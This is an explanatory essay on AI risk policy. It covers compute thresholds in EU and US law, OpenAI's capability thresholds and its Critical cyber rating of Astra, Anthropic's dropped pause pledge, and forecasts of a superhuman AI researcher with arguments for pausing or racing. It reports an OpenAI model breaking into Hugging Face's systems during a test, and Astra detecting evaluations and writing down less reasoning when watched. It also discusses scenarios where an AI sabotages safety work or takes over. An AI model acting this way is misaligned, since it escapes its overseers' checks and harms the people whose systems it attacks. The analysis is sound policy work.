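The repeal took effect in April 2026, and its opponents are challenging it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Health and environmental groups filed one case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists as ongoing in *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. Jones Day (2026) counted 24 states, ten cities and five counties among the parties to another. The climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That? reported in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that by mid-August the court had not yet scheduled the main written arguments.

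While the repeal stands, an EPA official who accepts the climate models has no duty under the 2009 finding to regulate vehicles. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council explained in The Independent's *What to know about EPA decision to revoke a scientific finding* that a future administration would have to make a new finding, which could take years. If the courts accept the EPA's reading of the Act, a new finding would not be enough, and Congress would have to change the law.

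### Training compute as a rough model of risk

Lawmakers writing rules for AI have often used a number as the trigger. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a typical language model it is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

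The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can extend these duties to models below the threshold. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

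California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. Llama 3.1 falls between the two. California also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. This condition reflects a judgement about who can afford the work, since revenue doesn't measure danger. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days.

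A compute threshold is a very simple model of risk, in which danger depends on one input and jumps at a single value. It will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and a model with that ability could fall below both thresholds. Developers can also improve a model by training it to reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that such advances can produce new abilities with less training than before.

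Compute still has advantages as a trigger. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a model cannot lower it by doing badly on purpose, as it might lower its score on a safety test. Crossing the threshold also has fairly mild consequences, so a rough indicator can be good enough to trigger testing even if it is far too rough for deciding whether to ban the model.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

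Some AI companies have promised to respond to what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. People often call these promises if-then commitments. OpenAI's version covers severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
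| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
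| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

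The last row is relevant to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because OpenAI would reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it built one. The framework also requires additional safeguards for models that are only forecast to reach Critical, so someone at OpenAI who accepted such a forecast about its next model would already have a duty to act. That duty is much weaker than Ruth's ten-year pause, since the halt can end once the company has specified its safeguards. A doubling of the pace, which METR estimated for Anthropic, would fall well short of the fivefold threshold.

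OpenAI measures progress towards these thresholds with tests that stand in for the real danger. In one biology test, a model predicts how altered versions of a protein behave in the laboratory. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a provisional warning level of 0.60, which OpenAI chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI admits that setting such a level is difficult. It also retired an older biology test, partly because an identifier in the test's software had revealed to some versions of the model how many answers were correct.

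OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results with other evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor. But it objected that the framework doesn't specify how confident the company must be in its safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

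### How OpenAI responded to Astra

OpenAI soon had to apply the framework to an important product. In July 2026, during a hacking test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then evaluated a different model, Astra, and concluded in early August that it could not rule out Critical ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That was enough for OpenAI to add monitoring, tighten security and pause any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

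OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The threshold doesn't fully explain these decisions, because the two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company did accept real burdens, including monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

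OpenAI announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached Critical ability and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after first saying it could not rule out Critical ability.

Both parts of the announcement required judgement. Astra had broken into an official release of a browser and taken control of an operating system without expert guidance. But the outside testing company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the framework's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI took the cautious view. The framework also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase no more exact than "endanger" in the Clean Air Act. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the previous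 model. OpenAI also had monitoring and limits on access, but no formula determines whether these safeguards were sufficient.

The UK government's AI Security Institute later strengthened the case for the rating. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute concluded that both models can take over a well-defended simulated network on their own, with no known route of attack. That comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, which includes carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given a general goal.

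A setup error in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login details, as Mathur also reported. The network also had no active defenders. So the result is strong evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside.

Under OpenAI's framework, the result doesn't trigger a new halt, because the company had already rated both models Critical and judged their safeguards sufficient. OpenAI must review the safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but this result isn't such evidence because the institute had switched them off for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the network at a median cost of $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra, but the framework has no threshold that separates the two. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no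 level above Critical to test for. Once a model reaches the top of the scale, any stricter response to further progress depends on a new judgement about its safeguards.

### Changing the response without changing the risk estimate

A company can change how it will respond to a model even if the model's capabilities and the company's estimate of its danger stay the same. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

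Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had also hoped that its policy would lead governments and other companies to adopt similar rules, but that had mostly not happened.

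This reasoning can be coherent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company thinks its next model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. In 2023 it expects rivals to join a pause, which would cut the chance to 1%. By 2026 it expects them to continue, and thinks that if it paused, a less careful rival would build a model with a 6% chance. The company should pause in 2023 and carry on in 2026, because its forecast of what a pause would achieve has changed, even though its estimate for its own model is still 4%.

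Critics still have good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise knowing that a pause could be costly. The belief that stopping would only help less careful companies is also convenient for a company that profits from continuing. If three companies all reason this way, none will stop, even if each would prefer that all three did. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision.

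A company worried about its rivals could promise to pause if they do too, and help develop ways of checking that everyone has stopped. This would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone while preserving some of the original promise. It would have no effect unless other companies or governments took part.

### When to commit early

The best argument for fixing a response early is that people judge evidence more honestly when they don't yet know whom the response will hurt. In the experiments on solution aversion, disliking a remedy lowered people's belief in the problem. OpenAI wrote its current definition of Critical cyber ability more than a year before having to apply it to Astra. If it had written the definition in August 2026, it would have had a strong commercial reason to set the threshold just above its new model's ability. A published definition also lets outsiders such as the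 AI Security Institute check the company's verdict against it.

But an automatic response also gives its opponents a reason to attack the finding that triggers it. Once a finding of endangerment required the EPA to regulate, opponents of regulation had more to gain from denying the danger, and the 2025 proposal did question how severe climate impacts are. Early commitment works better when the people who make the finding don't lose from the response. Courts can review the EPA's findings, whereas OpenAI's leaders make the final decision about products their own company sells.

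Triggers also go out of date. OpenAI has retired two hacking tests it used for the High threshold, because its models had become too good at them. The AI Security Institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In response to the result, Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

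In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on August 18, 2026, the company was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, even though it already thought Astra might have reached that level. Rewriting a rule can make it stricter as well as looser, and OpenAI has since added requirements. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes new safety reviews at each stage of development and says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

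Vague wording lasts longer than a number but constrains people less. "Endanger public health or welfare" was broad enough to cover greenhouse gases decades after Congress wrote it, but also broad enough for two administrations to read it in opposite ways. Everyone can tell whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but that figure may mean little in five years. Rule-makers can reduce the problem by reviewing precise thresholds on a fixed schedule and delaying when looser rules take effect, so that a company cannot relax a rule for a model that has already crossed the threshold. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, which exposes a change to criticism but doesn't delay it.

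Whether a fixed rule is better than discretion depends mostly on how much is lost when the response turns out to be needless. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. Officials under commercial pressure act on ten of the dangerous models and none of the harmless ones, while a fixed trigger catches 18 dangerous models and 16 harmless ones. If each missed dangerous model causes a loss of 50 units, the total loss under discretion is 10 × 50 = 500. Under the trigger it is 2 × 50 = 100, plus 16 times the loss from a needless response. The trigger is therefore better if a needless response causes a loss of less than 25 units. Extra testing could easily fall below that figure when a long pause would not, so a government could sensibly make testing automatic at a threshold but require a separate decision before imposing a pause.

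## AI timeline forecasts and the policies argued from them

No US law specifies what the government must do if forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher next year, so people have to argue for a response. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have argued for several. Some people accept much of their forecast but want quite different policies, and others reject it but want similar ones.

### From AI 2027 to Plan A

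*AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, combines a story with numerical forecasts. Towards the end, readers choose between two paths (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). On one, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). On the other, developers slow down. Readers of both endings will probably conclude that slowing down is better.

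But each ending describes only one way that choice could turn out. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs adopt in the story, because nobody can predict exactly what goals an AI will have. Even a reader who trusts the arrival dates can't compare racing with slowing from one example of each, because the comparison depends on the chance of disaster across all the ways each could go.

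In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The forecasters assume that America makes only good choices and that everyone else behaves as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America, and then work out what happens. America's most important choice is to regulate AI jointly with China.

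Plan A is therefore a forecast of what would happen if governments followed the policy it proposes. That makes it much more relevant to a decision than a forecast that assumes no slowdown, but the condition is hard to meet. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Supporters can reply that a plan may be the right one even if governments are unlikely to follow it, but a government deciding whether to begin also needs to know what happens if the plan breaks down halfway. If the plan had five steps, and each had an 80% chance of going as described once the earlier ones had, there would be a 33% chance of the whole plan going as described.

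Abandoning a long international agreement could be worse than never starting one. The group acknowledges that such an agreement could leave a great deal of computing power idle, and that companies could use it to advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Plan A would address this by giving each side the ability to destroy the other's computing power.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. One commenter on the announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. He wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as they do for some military technology. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, though he was open to them if there were the political will. He also said Plan S,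 a stricter alternative that other commenters preferred, might be better than Plan A. Kokotajlo and these critics all fear extinction and expect superintelligence soon, but they disagree about what each set of restrictions would achieve, which is the argument's second premise.

### What the call for a pause assumes

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four measures that the United States could adopt alone:

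- a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers
- a fixed split, such as 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk

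In the illustrative figures for the last measure, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed. With the limit in place, it falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. The proposal calls this level of risk enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

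These figures are guesses, but they are the right kind for choosing a policy because they compare outcomes with and without it. If they are roughly right, the dispute between Ruth and Tomas hardly matters. Suppose a takeover would kill everyone and the limit would delay superintelligence by a year. Tomas, who counts only people now alive, would expect 0.25 × 1,400 = 350 years of life at full speed and about 0.975 × 0.60 × 1,400 = 819 years with the limit. He would accept a delay of more than 30 years for that reduction in risk. He opposed Ruth's pause because it took ten years to reduce the risk from 20% to 10%.

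The August proposal also contains a rule that the government should slow AI aggressively at about the time an Automated Coder arrives. Its authors agreed on this rule but disagreed about whether to start immediately, partly because their median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately was clearly good, and others thought it neutral or only slightly good. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier and called a pause or a substantial slowing urgent. They were applying a rule they had published three months before, which is some evidence that they didn't choose the forecast to suit the policy.

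The rule still needs support from more than a date. The argument for a pause depends on at least these claims, some of which the November update leaves unstated:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Premise it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | Empirical | 1. The model is reliable |
| Companies are not on track to align it | Empirical | 2. What each policy would cause |
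| A misaligned AI researcher would build successors that people could not control | Empirical | 2 |
| China could probably steal the training recipe | Empirical | 2 |
| A pause would make these outcomes less likely | Empirical | 2 |
| A government should act on these forecasters' probabilities | Judgement about evidence | 3. Which probabilities to use |
| Losing control of AI would be worse than what a pause would sacrifice | Evaluative | 4. The welfare function |
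| A substantial chance of losing control is enough reason to act | Evaluative | 5. The decision rule |

The timeline model supports only the first claim. The third claim describes a mechanism that the model doesn't include. An AI that does most of a company's research and has aims its makers did not intend could sabotage safety work or train the next model to share its aims. Each generation could then be further from what people wanted and harder to check. Someone who accepts the 2027 date but thinks companies would notice this in time would find the date much less alarming.

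### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing to build superintelligence, and he expected AI to advance about as fast as the AI Futures Project does. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he predicted that AI could plausibly match human experts by 2027 and that superintelligence would soon follow. He argued that the United States and its allies had to build superintelligence before China did, because whoever controlled it would have a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of the work and wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far better.

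Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly for safety, because a country that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, has time to stop and fix a dangerous system. He therefore agreed with advocates of a pause that time is valuable near the end. But he wanted to gain that time by going faster first, and the AI Futures Project thinks that going faster uses it up.

So far the United States has neither the long lead nor the security he wanted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind. The government has not taken over the companies' research. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American models. If China can copy a model soon after an American company finishes it, racing gives the United States almost no lead to use for safety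 work.

President Trump gave a shorter version of the case for racing in September 2026, when reporters asked him about the dangers of AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he said, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, and he accused critics of raising things that won't happen. His argument depends on being right that they won't happen, because winning the race is worth little to a country that can't control what it has built.

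Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence first if it races and a 60% chance if it slows. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's takeover risks, 75% for racing and 40% for slowing, would put the chance that America gets there first and stays in control at 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% if it races and 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% if it slows. Someone who thinks the risks are only 10% and 5% would get 81% and 57%, which favors racing. Both want America to win, but they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

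The drop from 90% to 60% is also open to dispute. Chinese companies rely partly on training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and on copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk builds on the AI Futures Project's work.

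ChinaTalk also argues that limits on computing power are less damaging than they sound, since each step in capability takes several times as much as the last. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year, a company that gives up half its supply falls six months behind where it would have been. But a company that cut its capabilities research from 50% of its computing power to the 5% in the August proposal would fall about 20 months behind. That is far more than the present lead, even if rivals had less to copy. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the United States to keep up a slowdown alone for much more than a year, and wants it to speed up again if China is about to take the lead. These figures support a short American slowdown without a treaty, but not an indefinite one.

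Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, also attacked Plan A. According to Semafor, they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But Plan A doesn't depend on that being inevitable, since a 40% or even a 5% chance could justify a great deal of caution. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and his plan includes enough progress to make the world much richer. To refute the plan, accelerationists have to show that the danger is small or that the delay would do more harm than Kokotajlo expects.

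### Amodei's middle way

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so his view of how fast to develop AI directly affects the outcome. Earlier in 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that described many ways AI could go terribly wrong. Häggström read it as still treating pushing ahead as the only option, and called it a case for accelerating AI. Amodei had dismissed the most pessimistic arguments about misaligned AI partly because, he said, people who don't build AI every day misjudge how often neat theories fail. Häggström replied that if Amodei knows from experience why the theories fail, he should explain it.

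On September 12, Amodei changed his recommendation and wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

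His reasons for building AI had not changed. NDTV quotes him as writing that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* also quotes him as saying that "pacing does not mean halting". Companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on common standards, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries as far as possible.

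Lifland and Amodei therefore agree that AI is close to speeding up its own development and that this is dangerous. Amodei expects more harm from a halt than Lifland does, because he thinks authoritarian countries would benefit, and he is more confident that developers can make models safe while they keep improving them. ChinaTalk's estimates are some evidence against the belief that authoritarian countries would benefit, at least for a slowdown of a few months.

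The second depends on whether evaluators can tell when a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether the model was safe. Evaluators with better access may do better, but Amodei's plan requires them to be able to reject a model and to be right when they approve one. Häggström had made the related point that a misaligned AI might have reasons to hide how capable it was, in response to Amodei's remark that everyone in Washington would know if superhuman AI existed.

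Amodei's change of mind answers part of Häggström's earlier criticism, but not his demand that most of the world's people consent first. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and polls suggest that Americans, at least, haven't agreed to such a risk. Wiblin reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five want safety rules even if the rules slow it down. Those answers show support for caution, though not necessarily for a complete halt. Häggström and Amodei could agree on every factual question and still disagree about whether Amodei has the right to decide.

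Amodei's essay also has a commercial explanation. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and an analyst told TheWrap that a company that markets itself on safety had to say something. This is a good reason to check whether Anthropic slows down, but it doesn't show that Amodei's reasons are bad. Rodriguez identifies a more basic obstacle to slowing down, which is that no company wants to go first.

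### Christiano's reason for slowing early

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made chatbots like ChatGPT practical, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He put the risk at something like a coin flip if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, and hoped it was much lower in practice. He also said nobody has a quantitative model for such an event, so any number is a subjective opinion.

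His opinion had changed quickly. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). His two main reasons were AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and the reports from METR and Anthropic of faster progress.

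Trusting Christiano means trusting a well-informed person's judgement, since there is no model whose record anyone could check. He admits that AI has advanced much faster than he predicted. That supports the direction of his revision more than its size, and the size can affect whether a pause is justified. If a pause would halve the chance of a takeover but sacrifice a twentieth of what a takeover would destroy, it would be worthwhile when the chance without a pause was above 10%. His September figure for the coming year is too low to justify that pause, his November figure is close to the threshold, and the coin flip is well above it.

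But Christiano also has an argument for slowing now that depends less on the exact probability. Companies' security is too weak to protect an obviously dangerous system. If they wait until they have built one before pausing, someone could steal it during the pause, and they would then be racing a less careful rival with the same system. He told an interviewer that this would make slowing down in the middle of very rapid progress "very costly and painful." Companies that slow down earlier can improve their security before they build such a system.

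This is close to the opposite of Bostrom's advice to reach the finished system quickly and pause just before using it. That advice assumes that developers can keep control of the system while they study it. If Christiano is right about theft, just before use is the worst time to pause. Bostrom and Christiano could agree on the arrival date and on whose lives count, and still disagree about when to pause because they differ on a prediction about computer security. That prediction would also be easier to test than most claims about superintelligence, because a government could hire experts to try to steal a model.

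It is less clear how strong a slowdown Christiano wants. In his lecture he says that we may need to slow or stop, the introduction says he thinks we should probably slow now, and thezvi understands him to want a pause in work on better frontier methods until security and alignment are ready. He also warns, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), that it would be risky not to use such systems while other companies and countries do. This makes him more sympathetic to Amodei's worry than a call for a pause alone would suggest.

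### Rejecting the forecast and sharing some of the policies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, set out a rival picture in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to take decades after a method is invented for people to build products with it and for firms, hospitals and courts to change how they work. They also expect people to keep control of AI by the means that already work for other powerful technologies, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system is allowed to do.

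Events since then have gone against any expectation that AI's abilities would advance slowly. Christiano points to a test built from freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems completed under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and complete about 40% now, as Infobae reports. But success on a test doesn't mean that firms have reorganised around AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim could still be true. Their claim looks weakest for AI research itself, because an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts before it uses a new model to build the next one. METR's study suggests that at least one company has sped up considerably by doing so.

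Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of the claims in the argument for a pause, including the first. They also object to restricting who can build AI, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. The AI Futures Project would consider resilience far too little if a superhuman AI researcher is a year away.

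Even so, the two groups support some of the same policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen listing what they agreed on, including transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and a government that can follow what the companies are doing. These measures are useful on either forecast, because they help regulators find ordinary failures if AI is a normal technology and give warning if it is about to improve itself.

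Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, looked for policies of this kind. They think there is real evidence of progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure that automation would greatly speed up AI or cause severe harm, and they don't know whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Some of their policies would help the government understand AI research, and others would develop ways to verify an international agreement or make society more resilient. The AI Futures Project wants several of the same policies as preparation for a pause.

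The agreement could end when the auditors report something alarming. Lifland and his coauthors want auditors inside AI companies partly so that the government can enforce limits. If the auditors found that AI was doing nearly all of a company's research, Lifland would want the government to impose them. Narayanan and Kapoor could read the same report as evidence that one industry had adopted AI quickly.

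People can also agree on a pause without sharing a forecast. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join Harvard as a professor of public policy, calls himself "anti-timelines" and isn't very worried that rogue superintelligence will cause extinction. He fears that a few companies will gain enormous power while the public grows weaker. Shapira reports in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that Casper supports a pause anyway. Casper also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals, because he doesn't trust the creators. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project would make companies spend a quarter of their computing power on safety research. Casper and Kokotajlo could both vote for a pause but disagree about what researchers should do during it.

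### Turning a forecast into a policy that could pass

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, share much of the alarm but think a treaty with China is unrealistic. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris argues that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped. The brothers expect a deal only after an AI disaster that kills many people, and want the United States to have the means to enforce it ready by then. They disagree with Plan A about whether governments would adopt and keep the agreement, not about whether it would help.

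Domestic law faces obstacles too. Wiblin explains that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, that Trump strongly opposes binding AI rules, and that overriding his veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives. The measures he thinks could pass include better protection of models against theft, and possibly whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. Christiano says companies need better security before they can safely slow down. A government that can't agree on a pause could therefore still make a later one less dangerous by improving security.

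In May 2025 Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, complained that almost nobody was working to connect AI forecasts to campaigns for AI laws. He argued that AI safety advocates had good predictions but ignored them when choosing policies. For example, they promoted rules based on training compute, although they could have foreseen that compute would become a less precise guide to danger. He thinks that AI laws pass mainly during brief windows, such as after the first serious misuse or the first visible job losses, and that advocates need to predict and prepare for those windows.

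The complaint is less true now. The AI Futures Project has since published Plan A and its proposals for the United States, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to a list of the project's posts. But much of this work explains what a good policy would look like if governments adopted it. Leicht also wanted a forecast of when politicians will be willing to act and what they will then accept, which a timeline model doesn't provide.

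Leicht recommends that each organisation bet on one narrow prediction. An organisation that expects mass unemployment first should ally itself with unions, and one that expects a catastrophic attack should build security expertise. This seems to conflict with Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to choose plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

The two pieces of advice fit different people. Suppose AI could develop in three equally likely ways. An organisation that specialises in one has a 30% chance of getting a good law passed if that one occurs and no chance otherwise, while an organisation that prepares a little for all three has a 5% chance whatever happens. Three organisations that each specialise in a different development have a 30% chance between them, compared with about 14% for three that hedge. If all three specialise in the same development, their chance falls to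 about 22%, because they achieve nothing if either of the other two occurs. Leicht acknowledges that a failed bet could destroy an organisation, and he relies on other organisations having bet differently.

Mowshowitz's advice suits a government better, because a government can't rely on another one to have prepared its country for the other cases. It could tighten security at AI companies and train auditors now, in case a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and keep funding safety research that would take ten years, in case it doesn't.
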